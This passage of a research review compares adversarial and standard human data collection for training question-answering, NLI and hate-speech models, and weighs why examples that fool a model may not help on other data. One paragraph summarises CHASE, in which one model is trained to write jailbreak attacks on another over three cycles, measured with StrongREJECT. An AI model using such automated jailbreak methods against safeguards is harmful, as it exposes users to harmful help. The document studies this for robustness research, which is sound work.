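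The published table of out-of-domain results for these mixtures may contain a copying error. The baseline rows for BERT and ELECTRA look like duplicates, and the row for ELECTRA trained on the original data plus the fooled set nearly repeats BERT's row on 11 of the 12 datasets. Two different models are unlikely to score almost identically on so many tests. The finding that BERT did worse on 9 of 12 datasets does not depend on these rows.

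### A second randomized experiment with a different result

*Models in the Loop* mainly tests software that suggests draft questions to writers, but it begins with a plain comparison of standard and adversarial collection. The researchers assigned workers to groups at random, gave every group passages from the same pool and collected 2,000 checked questions per group. They trained a new copy of ELECTRA on each set and tested every copy on the same 12 datasets. The scores below are F1.

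| Dataset | Content | Standard | Adversarial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 84.9 | 85.0 | +0.1 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 64.5 | 65.3 | +0.8 |
| RelExt | Facts about people and things | 81.9 | 83.4 | +1.5 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 50.4 | 55.5 | +5.1 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research | 61.5 | 66.9 | +5.4 |
| NewsQA | News stories | 51.7 | 57.2 | +5.5 |
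| RACE | School English exams | 38.1 | 44.1 | +6.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 55.9 | 62.2 | +6.3 |
| Natural Questions | Search queries | 58.9 | 65.4 | +6.5 |
| TextbookQA | School science textbooks | 31.3 | 41.1 | +9.8 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic | 28.1 | 43.4 | +15.3 |
| SearchQA | Quiz-show clues | 16.5 | 36.6 | +20.1 |
| Average | | 52.0 | 58.8 | +6.8 |

Adversarial data also raised F1 on Bartolo and colleagues' three adversarial tests by 6 to 10 points, much as in the larger study.

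The size of the out-of-domain gain is uncertain. SearchQA and DROP account for more than 40% of it, and without them the average gain is 4.7 points. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated training runs, and the SearchQA score looks unstable, ranging from 16.5 to 37.4 across the 20 ways of collecting data that the researchers tried.

The direction of the gain looks more secure. Average scores on the 12 datasets ranged from 54.5 to 58.8 in the 16 conditions where writers tried to fool a model, and from 52.0 to 54.3 in the four where they did not. Every condition in the first group therefore scored higher than every condition in the second, though the smallest difference was only 0.2.

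Mixing in standard data reduced the advantage of adversarial data but didn't remove it. When the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each set, the average score on the 12 datasets was 56.1 with standard questions and 60.1 with adversarial ones. Adversarial data also no longer lowered the score on the ordinary SQuAD test, which was 88.9 with the standard mixture and 89.3 with the adversarial one.

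This experiment gives even stronger evidence that success at fooling the model is not what makes the data useful. The model in the loop had already trained on adversarial questions and was very hard to fool. Checkers confirmed that it got only 1.86% of the adversarial group's questions wrong and 0.63% of the standard group's, or about 37 and 13 questions in a set of 2,000. Two dozen or so extra errors are unlikely to explain a gain of nearly seven points, so trying to fool the model probably changed the other questions too.

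In the other conditions, higher fooling rates went with better scores on adversarial questions and worse scores elsewhere, the same trade-off that Kaushik and colleagues found. Of the 16 conditions with a model in the loop, five had confirmed fooling rates below 3%. These averaged 57.5 on the 12 datasets and 25.6 on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, while the 11 conditions with higher fooling rates averaged 55.8 and 28.7. The comparison is rough, because the conditions also differed in the drafts that writers saw, and some of the drafting software had been trained on adversarial questions from the same collection as the tests.

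### Why the two experiments might disagree

One possible explanation is the amount of training data. A model that learns question answering from 2,000 examples may gain a lot from their variety, while 11,300 standard questions may already be varied enough. *Models in the Loop* warns that its training sets are small and that adversarial collection helps more when data are scarce.

The experiments also selected questions differently. The smaller one kept every valid question the adversarial group wrote, so its set resembles Kaushik and colleagues' random set more than their fooled set. Its checks were stricter too, because three other people judged every question.

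The strength of the model in the loop may also matter. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, writers attacked models with no adversarial training and could fool them with fairly simple changes in the kind of question they asked. In the other experiment, attacks almost always failed, so the adversarial questions may have stayed closer to ordinary ones while still being more varied than the standard group's. No study changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which reversed the result.

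### Related evidence with a fixed amount of data

Later work on a different kind of adversarial example suggests that the proportion of such data matters. In *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of texts that are nearly identical but have different labels. These pairs are like the perturbations in the hate-speech study by Vidgen and colleagues, but nobody wrote them to fool a model. The researchers kept the training set the same size and replaced ordinary examples with these pairs.

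In one experiment, BERT learned from 2,000 examples to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives its accuracy on Amazon and Yelp reviews, on Twitter posts, and on a "contrast" test built from the same sort of near-copies.

| Negative near-copies per 100 positive reviews | Amazon | Yelp | Twitter | Contrast test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 86.5 |
| 10 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 77.8 | 89.2 |
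| 30 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 73.7 | 89.3 |
| 90 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 70.4 | 92.9 |

A small share of near-copies helped slightly or did no harm on text from other sources. A large share gave the best score on the contrast test and the worst scores on the other three tests. The benefit was clearer on two synthetic or scientific tasks. In one, BERT had to detect combinations of keywords in medical abstracts, and 10 near-copies per 100 positive examples raised its F1 from 47.6 to 62.9.

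The result for reviews is fragile. The gain on Twitter is hardly larger than the baseline's standard error (3.6 points), and RoBERTa's score on Twitter fell from 76.6 to 68.7 with 10 near-copies per 100.

*The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) provides less direct evidence. It compares models trained on SQuAD with models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that look answerable but are not. The SQuAD 2.0 models scored slightly lower on five ordinary datasets from other sources (53.7% against 54.5% on average). When the researchers attacked the models by altering the inputs in those datasets, the SQuAD 2.0 models did better on four of the five, by 2.9 to 5.2 points. But SQuAD 2.0 is also larger, so the comparison does not hold the amount of data fixed.

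In robotics, *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) reports that robots learned better from demonstrations in which people changed the scene or the instructions partway through than from larger sets of conventional demonstrations. The changes made the task harder for the human operator guiding the robot, and there was no trained model to fool. The result fits the idea that varied, difficult data can be more useful than a larger amount of conventional data, but it is little evidence on whether people should collect such data by looking for a model's mistakes.

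### How far the results reach

Both randomized experiments used models from 2018 to 2020 for span question answering. These models needed thousands of examples to learn the task, so the choice of examples largely determined what they learned. A current language model can answer such questions before any task-specific training, so a few thousand adversarial examples would change less of its behaviour. Neither experiment shows whether its performance on other data would also drop less.

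The scores also vary between training runs, especially with small training sets. When Elangovan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 500 reviews, its average score over five runs had a standard error of 4 to 9 points on some tests. Kaushik and colleagues repeated their runs and still saw high variance, so a difference of a point or two on a single dataset could easily be noise. Their result for BERT is less likely to be noise, because it covers nine datasets and many of the gaps exceed 10 points.

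Adversarial examples cost more to collect than the same number of standard ones. In *Models in the Loop*, adversarial questions took slightly longer to write (a median of 61.5 seconds against 57.2), and the bonuses were an added expense. The cost per example is much higher if a developer keeps only the questions that fool the model. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, the standard writers also produced five questions per passage, but the matched comparison used only as many of these as there were adversarial questions that had fooled the model. A developer with the same budget could have trained on all five, so the comparison favored the questions that fooled the model, yet training on them still did worse on most of the 12 datasets.

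Kaushik and colleagues also ran only one round. Their writers attacked models that had never trained on adversarial data, so many of them could succeed with the same few kinds of question, and the design gave them no reason to look for new ones. Wallace and colleagues argue that a single round is therefore an unfair test, and they ran their 20-round study in response.

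## Does the answer change after many rounds?

The answer changed in the one study that ran long enough to test it. Wallace and colleagues collected NLI examples for 20 rounds. Standard data produced the better model for the first four rounds, but by round 20 a model trained on dynamic adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the same number of standard examples. However, all the training and test examples were about the same ten passages, so the result shows how well the data covered a small domain and is much weaker evidence about other text.

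Earlier studies mostly stopped after one to three rounds. Wallace and colleagues ran more, arguing that the benefit comes from many rounds that together cover most of the task.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The standard, static and dynamic groups each produced 550 checked hypotheses per round, or 11,000 over 20 rounds. That is 1,100 per passage for each group. Kaushik and colleagues trained on about as many questions in total but spread them over far more passages.

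After each round, the researchers trained RoBERTa-large on the examples each group had written so far. Only the dynamic group then got a newly trained model to attack. The researchers tested the models on the expert-written set of about 1,000 examples on the same passages, which avoids the selection effect that complicates most of the older multi-round results.

Using only ten passages makes a long run practical. Twenty rounds on ten passages can cover a much larger share of the examples people would think to write than 20 rounds on all of Wikipedia could. But the study can't show how many rounds a larger domain would need.

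### The crossover

By round 20, the model trained on dynamic data answered 84.4% of the test correctly, while people answered 93.2%. The accuracy of the model trained on standard data follows from the 26% figure by arithmetic. Its error rate must be

$$\frac{100 - 84.4}{1 - 0.26} \approx 21.1\%,$$

which puts its accuracy at about 78.9%, or 5.5 points lower. On 1,000 test examples this means about 211 errors for standard data, 156 for dynamic data and 68 for people. Dynamic data therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between the standard model and people.

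The 5.5-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test examples. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points if the two scores were independent, and it is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions. This calculation ignores variation between training runs and treats the ten passages as the whole domain.

If Wallace and colleagues had stopped after four rounds, when each group had written only 2,200 examples, they would have reached the opposite conclusion and agreed with Kaushik and colleagues. But the amount of data that models trained on adversarial examples need to outperform the others varies between studies. In *Models in the Loop*, they were already ahead with 2,000 examples, while in the study by Kaushik and colleagues they were still behind with 11,300. Those 11,300 came from a single round against models that never changed, while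 Wallace and colleagues' 11,000 came from 20 rounds against a model that kept improving. This contrast fits Wallace and colleagues' argument that the number of rounds matters, although the two studies also differ in task, passages and tests.

A rough calculation shows how the order could reverse. Suppose one kind of inference appears in one of every 20 hypotheses that people write unprompted, and another in one of every 5,000. After four rounds, the standard group has written about 110 examples of the common kind and probably none of the rare kind. After 20 rounds, it has written 550 of the common kind, most of which teach the model little, and about two of the rare kind. Adversarial writers who discover the rare kind can produce dozens of examples in a single round, but they neglect the common kind if the model already handles it. The broad coverage of standard data therefore helps more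 in early rounds, but once the model has learned the common kinds, the rare ones account for more of its remaining errors.

### Fooling rates against a fixed model and a changing one

Over the 20 rounds, the fooling rate fell for the dynamic group but moved up and down without a lasting trend for the static group. This is better evidence than the falling rates in *Adversarial NLI* that retraining made the model harder to fool, because in that paper the architecture changed along with the training data. In this experiment, both groups started with the same model and wrote about the same passages. If writers had become tired or careless, the static group's rate should have fallen too.

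Dynamic writers' rate may also fall partly because they run out of ideas, since they have to keep finding new tricks about the same ten passages. In *Hatemoji*, a study of hate speech written with emoji, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) warn that annotators can exhaust their creativity and start to write unrealistic or overly simple examples. As long as the attackers are the same people, the defender can't tell whether the model has become more robust or the attackers have run out of ideas. The difference shows when someone with a new idea attacks the model.

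Strong models can also lead people to write bad questions. *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024) describes writers who tried to beat question-answering systems built on large language models. Many of their questions were so vague that neither people nor models could answer them. Writers trained to write good questions for humans produced a much higher share of usable ones. Over many rounds, then, a drop in how often writers fool the model is informative only if independent people keep checking the examples, as they did here.

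### What the later rounds added

Wallace and colleagues compared the three datasets to find out why dynamic data eventually gave better results. The adversarial examples had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and their sentences were more complex. They also contained fewer annotation artifacts, which are cues that reveal the label without the premise. For example, a writer who needs a false hypothesis often inserts "never" into a true one, so a model can learn to label hypotheses containing "never" as contradictions.

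Dynamic collection gives writers a reason to undo such cues. Once the retrained model relies on "never", the easiest way to fool it is to write a true hypothesis that contains the word, and the next version trains on that counterexample. Against a static model, writers have no new cue to exploit. Artifacts don't disappear, though. *Adversarial NLI* reported strong scores for a model that saw only the hypothesis.

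These differences between the datasets provide correlational evidence. The adversarial data was more diverse, more complex and less predictable, and Wallace and colleagues did not vary these properties separately. Two other studies come closer to separating their effects, but they reach different conclusions.

*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021) also used NLI. Linguists studied the examples as they came in and repeatedly added new constraints to the writing task to fill gaps in the data. The resulting examples were more reliably difficult than those from an ordinary protocol, with no loss of quality. But there was no evidence that training on them improved performance on data from other sources.

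The evidence for variety comes from a German hate-speech dataset. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) collected examples in four rounds, using a different way of finding them in each. They then added 800 examples, either from one round or drawn from all four, to the training data of a classifier trained on existing web datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy on the German version of HateCheck, averaged over ten random seeds. The classifier started at 76.8%.

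| Examples added to the training data | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 800 from round 1 (annotators' own attempts) | +2.8 |
| 800 from round 2 (mostly translated English adversarial examples) | +1.2 |
| 800 from round 3 (newspaper sentences that the model flagged as hate) | −2.1 |
| 800 from round 4 (mostly edits that flip the label of earlier examples) | +1.3 |
| 800 mixed from all four rounds | +9.8 |
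| All 7,701 | +12.2 |

Training on the 800 mixed examples produced four-fifths of the gain from a set almost ten times as large, and no single round came close. Label balance explains part of the difference. Almost three-quarters of the round 2 examples are hateful and almost none of the round 3 examples are, so training on either round alone pushes the classifier toward one answer. Rounds 1 and 4 are much better balanced, but each added less than three points.

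This supports the idea that the gains come from variety across rounds. It doesn't show that retraining is the best way to get variety, because Goldzycher and colleagues deliberately changed the collection method each time. The study also had no comparison group writing standard examples, so part of the gain may have come from adding any carefully checked data to a noisy web collection.

### A second model and two outside tests

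If dynamic writers only learned the quirks of RoBERTa, their data should help RoBERTa and no other model. To test this, Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, on each group's data.

| Model | Accuracy with standard data | Accuracy with dynamic data | Gain (points) | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78.9% (arithmetic) | 84.4% | 5.5 | 26% |
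| ALBERT | 83.1% | 85.8% | 2.7 (arithmetic) | 16% (arithmetic) |

ALBERT gained about half as much, 2.7 points in total. Writing examples against a fixed model raised its score by 1.5 points to 84.6%, and updating that model added another 1.2. On a test of 1,000 examples, 1.2 points is only 12 answers, and even the full gain is less than two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. The three methods rank in the order that the argument for dynamic collection predicts, but the evidence that the benefit transfers to another model is much weaker than the evidence for RoBERTa.

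The choice of model also matters. In the table, ALBERT trained only on standard data scored within 1.3 points of RoBERTa trained on 20 rounds of dynamic data. Switching from RoBERTa to ALBERT would have given about three-quarters of the benefit of the dynamic data without any adversarial examples.

The other limit on the claim is that none of the three collection methods improved accuracy on two tests unrelated to the ten passages, HANS and MNLI's mismatched test set. HANS is a set of NLI examples built to catch models that assume a hypothesis is true whenever all its words appear in the premise. For instance, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply that the judge thanked the lawyer. MNLI's mismatched test set contains kinds of text absent from MNLI's training data.

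This is disappointing for HANS in particular, since word overlap is the kind of shortcut that human attackers notice. Writers may produce many examples that defeat the shortcut, but with eleven thousand hypotheses about only ten passages, the model may learn facts about those passages instead of a general rule. Every passage in the expert test also appears in the training data, but the researchers could have tested this by keeping one or two passages out of training.

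The 20-round result is compatible with the earlier finding that adversarial data hurt on most of 12 other datasets. Kaushik and colleagues measured transfer to new domains after one round. Wallace and colleagues mainly measured transfer to new writers within one domain after twenty rounds, and that transfer improved. When they tested new domains, they found no gain from any method, including standard collection.

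Further training on a narrow adversarial set can make a model less accurate on other data. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) reports that further training on the first round of *Adversarial NLI* raised a model's accuracy on that round from 21% to 44%, but lowered it from 90% to 82% on SNLI and from 86% to 77% on MNLI. Nie and colleagues avoided this loss by also training on the standard data.

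### The same number of examples is not the same budget

Each adversarial example cost Wallace and colleagues about twice as much as a standard one. For the price of 11,000 dynamic examples, a developer could have bought about 22,000 standard ones, more than any group in the study wrote.

Doubling the standard data would have to cut the error rate by 26%, from 21.1% to 15.6%, to match dynamic data at equal cost. That is a large improvement to expect when the dataset already has 1,100 hypotheses per passage, many of which probably repeat one another. Dynamic collection therefore looks like the better value for this domain after 20 rounds, although after four rounds it was clearly worse because it cost more and produced a weaker model.

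Kiela and colleagues also expect later rounds to cost more, because fewer attempts succeed as models improve and people still have to validate the results. When the fooling rate halves, a developer who wants only examples that fool the model pays twice as much for each one, but a developer who trains on all valid examples largely avoids the increase.

### Shorter series on other tasks

Nobody appears to have repeated the 20-round comparison on another task. The closest thing to a long series of human-written attacks is in hate speech, where Kirk and colleagues added three rounds to the four by Vidgen and colleagues. In the new rounds, ten trained annotators had to include at least one emoji in every entry, for example in place of a group's name or a threatening verb.

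The share of original entries that fooled the model fell over the first four rounds, then jumped by 35 points in round 5 to more than 60%, above its level in round 1. It dropped by 24 points after one round of retraining, but by only one more point after the next. The switch from RoBERTa to the newer, stronger DeBERTa by round 5 should have made the jump smaller. The jump probably happened because earlier annotators had written few entries with emoji, so the first four rounds gave the model little protection against them.

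The test scores show the same pattern. The emoji test has 593 entries from rounds 5 to 7, and the text test has 4,119 from rounds 1 to 4. HatemojiCheck is a separate suite of 3,930 short statements built from templates.

| DeBERTa or BERTweet model trained through | F1, emoji test | F1, text test | Accuracy, HatemojiCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 49.0 | 84.7 | 77.9% |
| Round 5 | 76.9 | 83.7 | 87.9% |
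| Round 6 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 86.7% |
| Round 7 | 75.5 | 84.4 | 87.1% |

About 2,000 emoji examples produced nearly all of the gain, and the model lost only a point on ordinary text. The two later rounds added no measurable improvement. How the test examples were selected can't explain the plateau, because annotators wrote parts of the emoji test to fool each of the first three models but never attacked the last one. If the later rounds had helped, the last model should have had an advantage, but it scored slightly lower than the two before it.

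This plateau might have ended after more rounds, since it covers only three and standard data led for four in the 20-round study. The writers were also restricted to one form of attack, while those in the NLI study could use any trick on their ten passages, which leaves more to discover in later rounds. Kirk and colleagues had no standard group, so their series can't show a crossover.

In the German series by Goldzycher and colleagues, the rate at which annotators fooled the classifier fell more gently. Their own entries fooled it 41.3% of the time in round 1, 34.5% in round 2 and 31.3% in round 4, though the last two figures rest on only 138 and 160 entries. The earlier rounds raised test scores more than the later ones, and by the end macro F1 on the dataset's own test had risen from 62.3 to 82.2. This somewhat overstates the improvement, since about two-thirds of the dataset is examples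 the researchers kept because a version of the classifier had got them wrong. Scores on HateCheck, which has no such bias, rose similarly, while scores on the original web data dropped slightly.

Language models trained to refuse harmful requests show diminishing returns too, at least when other models write the attacks. *CHASE* (2026) ran three cycles of training one model to write attacks and another to withstand them. Researchers tested the defending model on five attack methods kept out of training, using StrongREJECT, which scores how much harmful help an answer gives from 0 to 1. The average score fell from about 0.48 before training (calculated from the published reductions) to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after the three cycles, with each drop roughly half the one before.

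Over the three cycles, the attacking model's success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, while the average StrongREJECT score of the answers it obtained fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The defending model therefore appears to have become easier to break when judged by the number of successful attacks, but harder to break when judged by the harm in its answers. The attack methods kept the same order of difficulty throughout, so further cycles reduced the weaknesses without changing which were worst. These cycles included no human-written attacks and no comparison group trained on an equal amount of standard data.

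## Why can examples that fool a model fail to help on other inputs?

Compared with ordinary questions, more of the questions that fool a model come from topics it handles badly, and more are labeled with wrong answers. Some are too hard to teach the model anything, and some exploit flaws that only one model has. Any of these differences could explain why Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on adversarial data did worse than models trained on standard data on most of 12 outside datasets. There is fairly good evidence that a skewed mix of questions and hard or faulty examples both contribute, but their effects are difficult to tell apart. The evidence is weaker that the data suit only the model they were written against. According to learning theory, no way of collecting data can guarantee gains on a new source without assumptions about that source.

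### Writers drift toward what the model finds hard

Adversarial writers earn a bonus when the model is wrong, so they have little reason to keep asking the kinds of questions it answers well. Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in their development sets. Each set has 1,130 questions for BERT and 1,456 for ELECTRA. In the table, "random" means any questions by the adversarial writers, and "fooled" means only those the model got wrong.

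| Model in the loop | First word | Standard | Random | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| BERT | Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| BERT | When | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| ELECTRA | What | 542 | 619 | 641 |
| ELECTRA | When | 223 | 157 | 86 |

Because assignment was random and the sets were matched by passage, these differences come from how the questions were collected. In BERT's sets, "what" questions rose from 37% of the standard questions to 52% of those that fooled the model, and the share of "when" questions fell by two-thirds. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at finding dates and names and that the writers noticed. A little under half of the shift already appears in the random set, which was not filtered for questions that fooled the model.

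A few writers broke the instructions by asking puzzles about the passage itself, such as which number in it is one digit less than the largest. Checkers removed most of these questions, but some remain in the data.

An invented example shows how such a shift can lower error on rare inputs and raise it on common ones. Take two regions with shares $p_1 = 0.96$ and $p_2 = 0.04$ of ordinary inputs. Suppose that the error in each region depends only on $n_k$, the number of training examples from that region:

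$$e_k = \frac{6}{\sqrt{n_k}} .$$

Quadrupling the number of examples then halves the error. A standard set of 10,000 examples draws from each region in its ordinary proportion, while 64% of an adversarial set of the same size comes from the rare region.

| | Standard set: examples | Standard set: error | Adversarial set: examples | Adversarial set: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common region | 9,600 | 6.1% | 3,600 | 10.0% |
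| Rare region | 400 | 30.0% | 6,400 | 7.5% |
| Total on ordinary inputs | | 7.1% | | 9.9% |
| Total on inputs in the adversarial mix | | 21.4% | | 8.4% |

The adversarial set wins easily on a test with the adversarial mix and loses on ordinary inputs, as in the randomized study.

A smaller skew would have helped. Under this rule, the total error on ordinary inputs is lowest when $n_k$ is proportional to $p_k^{2/3}$. Here, that means taking about 11% of the examples from the rare region instead of 4%, which lowers the total error to 6.8%. Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern with near-copies of film reviews, where a small share did little harm and a large share hurt. The skew also does less harm as data grow. With sixteen times as many examples in the same proportions, every error falls to a quarter, and the gap between the two sets falls from 2.8 points to 0.7. Real models carry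 some of what they learn from one region to another, so the actual numbers would differ.

In the randomized study, the more skewed the training set, the worse the model did on standard questions. On standard questions about new passages from the same source, RoBERTa's exact match score was 74.4 after standard training, 72.5 after training on the random set and 67.9 after training on questions written to fool BERT that succeeded. A change of subject matter can't explain this drop, because all the passages come from the same source.

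However, the same ordering would appear if the fooled set were noisier rather than skewed. If skew is the cause, the losses should fall mainly on the neglected types, such as questions about people and dates, but Kaushik and colleagues don't report scores by type. The explanation would be weaker if models trained on an adversarial set resampled to the standard mix of questions still did just as badly. Skew also doesn't easily explain the result from *Models in the Loop*, because it should do the most harm when data are scarce, and adversarial data did better there with only 2,000 questions. The skew in that experiment may have been small enough to help.

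Retraining between rounds should limit the skew, since a trick stops working once the model has learned it. Wallace and colleagues measured repetition in their three NLI datasets by pairing each example with the most similar other example in the same set. They scored each pair by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. The average was 41.2 for standard data, 41.9 for data written against a fixed model and 39.5 for data written against a changing one. Writers who faced the fixed model repeated themselves about as much as writers with no model to fool, while those who faced the changing model repeated themselves less. The differences are small, but the one between the two adversarial sets is statistically significant.

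### Some examples are too hard or wrongly labelled

Examples that fool a model can include some that it can't fit and some that are labeled with the wrong answer. The model learns little from the first kind and learns the wrong thing from the second.

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, looked for such examples by tracking a model's predictions as it trained. They trained RoBERTa on a dataset for $E$ passes and recorded, after each pass $e$, the probability $p_e(y_i \mid x_i)$ that the model gave to the correct label $y_i$ of example $x_i$. The average of these probabilities is the model's confidence on the example, and their standard deviation is its variability:

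$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\bigr)^2} .$$

Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model gets them wrong throughout training. Ambiguous examples have high variability, because the model's predictions on them keep changing. A question that fools a model could be hard-to-learn or ambiguous, and the only way to tell is to train a model on it.

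Many hard-to-learn examples are mistakes in the data. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences that test common sense. After retraining, RoBERTa's confidence on the flipped examples dropped. They then built a simple detector that used only the confidence score and ran it on the original data. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 examples it had flagged and 50 it had not, without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples mislabelled or unclear, against 13% of the others. On SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%.

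Difficult examples can also stop a model from learning at all. RoBERTa trained normally on the most ambiguous 25% of WinoGrande, but on the most ambiguous 17%, about 6,800 examples, it did no better than chance even after several restarts. It could learn from random subsets of the same size, and replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones made training succeed.

The randomized question-answering study shows signs of similar instability. Over ten training runs on the questions that had fooled BERT, its exact-match score on standard questions had a standard deviation of 10.0 points, compared with 0.5 for the standard training set. Combining these questions with the original 23,100 reduced the deviation to 1.4, but BERT still scored only 52.6, compared with 69.0 when the original questions were combined with standard ones instead. So unstable training explains at most some of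 the loss.

### Hard examples sometimes help

Swayamdipta and colleagues also found evidence that hard examples can be useful. They selected one-third of each of four datasets in different ways, trained RoBERTa on each selection, and tested it on data from outside the training set. In QNLI, one of the four, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
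|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.0 | 61.8 | 65.0 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 85.6 | 60.4 | 64.6 | 78.3 |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 87.2 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 87.6 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 83.9 |

The ambiguous examples were the most useful, but even the hard-to-learn third, despite all its label errors, beat a random third on every outside test and slightly beat the full dataset.

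Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, report larger gains from throwing away easy examples. Their algorithm, AFLite, works in four steps:

1. It trains RoBERTa on a tenth of the data and uses the result to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. It splits these examples at random many times. Each time, it trains a simple linear classifier on one part and tests it on the other.
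3. It gives each example a predictability score, the share of these tests in which the classifier labelled it correctly.
4. It removes the most predictable examples and repeats the process on the rest.

This filtering reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. Le Bras and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on the filtered set, on a random set of the same size, and on the full dataset. They tested all three models on HANS, which targets shortcuts based on word overlap. The table gives accuracy on the cases where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

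| Shortcut: assume entailment if the hypothesis is ... | All 550,000 | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

The filtered set's advantage over the random set is between 25 and 38 points. This probably overstates the gain in reasoning, because the correct answer in all these cases is "not entailed", so a model could score higher just by predicting entailment less often. The gains on other tests were smaller, and the random set did better on examples that require world knowledge (56.4 against 53.9).

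Selecting for difficulty helped in NLI, but in the study by Kaushik and colleagues, the questions that fooled the model were usually worse training data than a random sample of questions from the same writers. One difference is that the filtered set is 16 times as large as the set of questions that fooled BERT, so it probably still covers the common kinds of input. AFLite also averages over many classifiers, so an example is less likely to stay in the data because one model happened to get it wrong. Also, nobody wrote the SNLI examples to fool a model, so they contain no errors caused by writers trying to earn a bonus.

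Filtering can leave examples that are hard for people too, and it can remove useful data. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI more strictly, down to 92,000 training examples, human accuracy was 77.8% on the filtered test examples, compared with 88.1% on the full set, so some of the remaining examples are hard or unclear even for people. In image recognition, a large model scored 10.4% on a set of difficult photographs after training on the filtered 40% of a dataset, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on all of it. Restoring the easy images therefore improved the score more than filtering did over random selection.

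If hard or faulty examples cause the loss from adversarial data, removing the questions on which a model's confidence stays low should recover much of it. A smaller loss under strict checking would also fit this explanation. In the 20-round NLI study, each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses. Checkers discarded 37% of those that people wrote against the changing model and 30% of those that people wrote with no model, leaving 6,911 and 7,684. The dynamic set therefore gave the better model with 10% fewer examples. This fits the idea that errors cause much of the loss when checks are lighter, as they were in the question-answering study, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

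### Data can suit the model that selected them

People who write examples to fool one model may find flaws that other models don't have. Most of the evidence that selected data can be specific to one model comes from active learning, a related method that uses a model's predictions to select unlabelled examples for people to label next, usually those with the least certain predictions.

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether data that one model chose would help another. They used four text-classification datasets and three kinds of model: a support vector machine (SVM) using word counts, and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. All the models started from the same random 2.5% of the available texts. Each then repeatedly picked the texts it was least certain about, until it had chosen 10% or 20% of the total. They trained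 each model on the texts chosen by every model, and on random samples of the same size.

Models did better than with a random sample in 60.9% of the comparisons when they trained on examples they had chosen themselves, but in only 37.5% when another model had chosen the examples. For film reviews, with 20% of the texts, the LSTM's accuracy was 67.2% with a random sample, 67.0% with its own choices, 65.8% with the CNN's and 65.1% with the SVM's.

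Most of these losses are only a point or two, and they depend on the task. For recognising names in text, selected data usually beat random data even after the model is changed.

Adversarial examples seem to help models other than the one they were written to fool. Wallace and colleagues' data improved ALBERT, though less than it improved RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues found that questions written to fool BiDAF helped RoBERTa almost as much as questions written to fool RoBERTa itself.

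If adversarial examples were strongly tied to the model used to select them, we would also expect that model to benefit from them while others lose. In the randomized study, neither BERT nor ELECTRA had such an advantage with the questions written against it. This tie may shrink the gain when a developer switches models, but it can't be the main reason adversarial data did badly in this study.

### Gains on a new source depend on assumptions

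The remaining argument applies to any training data, adversarial or not. Kaushik and colleagues point out that work on adversarial collection usually relies on two unstated assumptions. One is that every input has a single right answer. The other is covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs may change between sources but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) .$$

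They note that neither assumption holds in general. Two question-answering datasets might list different answers to the same question, "New York" in one and "New York City" in the other. In NLI, people often disagree about whether a hypothesis is contradicted or merely unsupported, so Wallace and colleagues merged those two labels.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same, so a correctly labelled example can't teach a rule that is wrong elsewhere. This makes it reasonable to hope that adversarial examples will help on other inputs. A flexible enough model with unlimited data from every region would learn the right answers whatever the mix, and the skew from the first explanation would do no harm, but with limited data the mix still matters.

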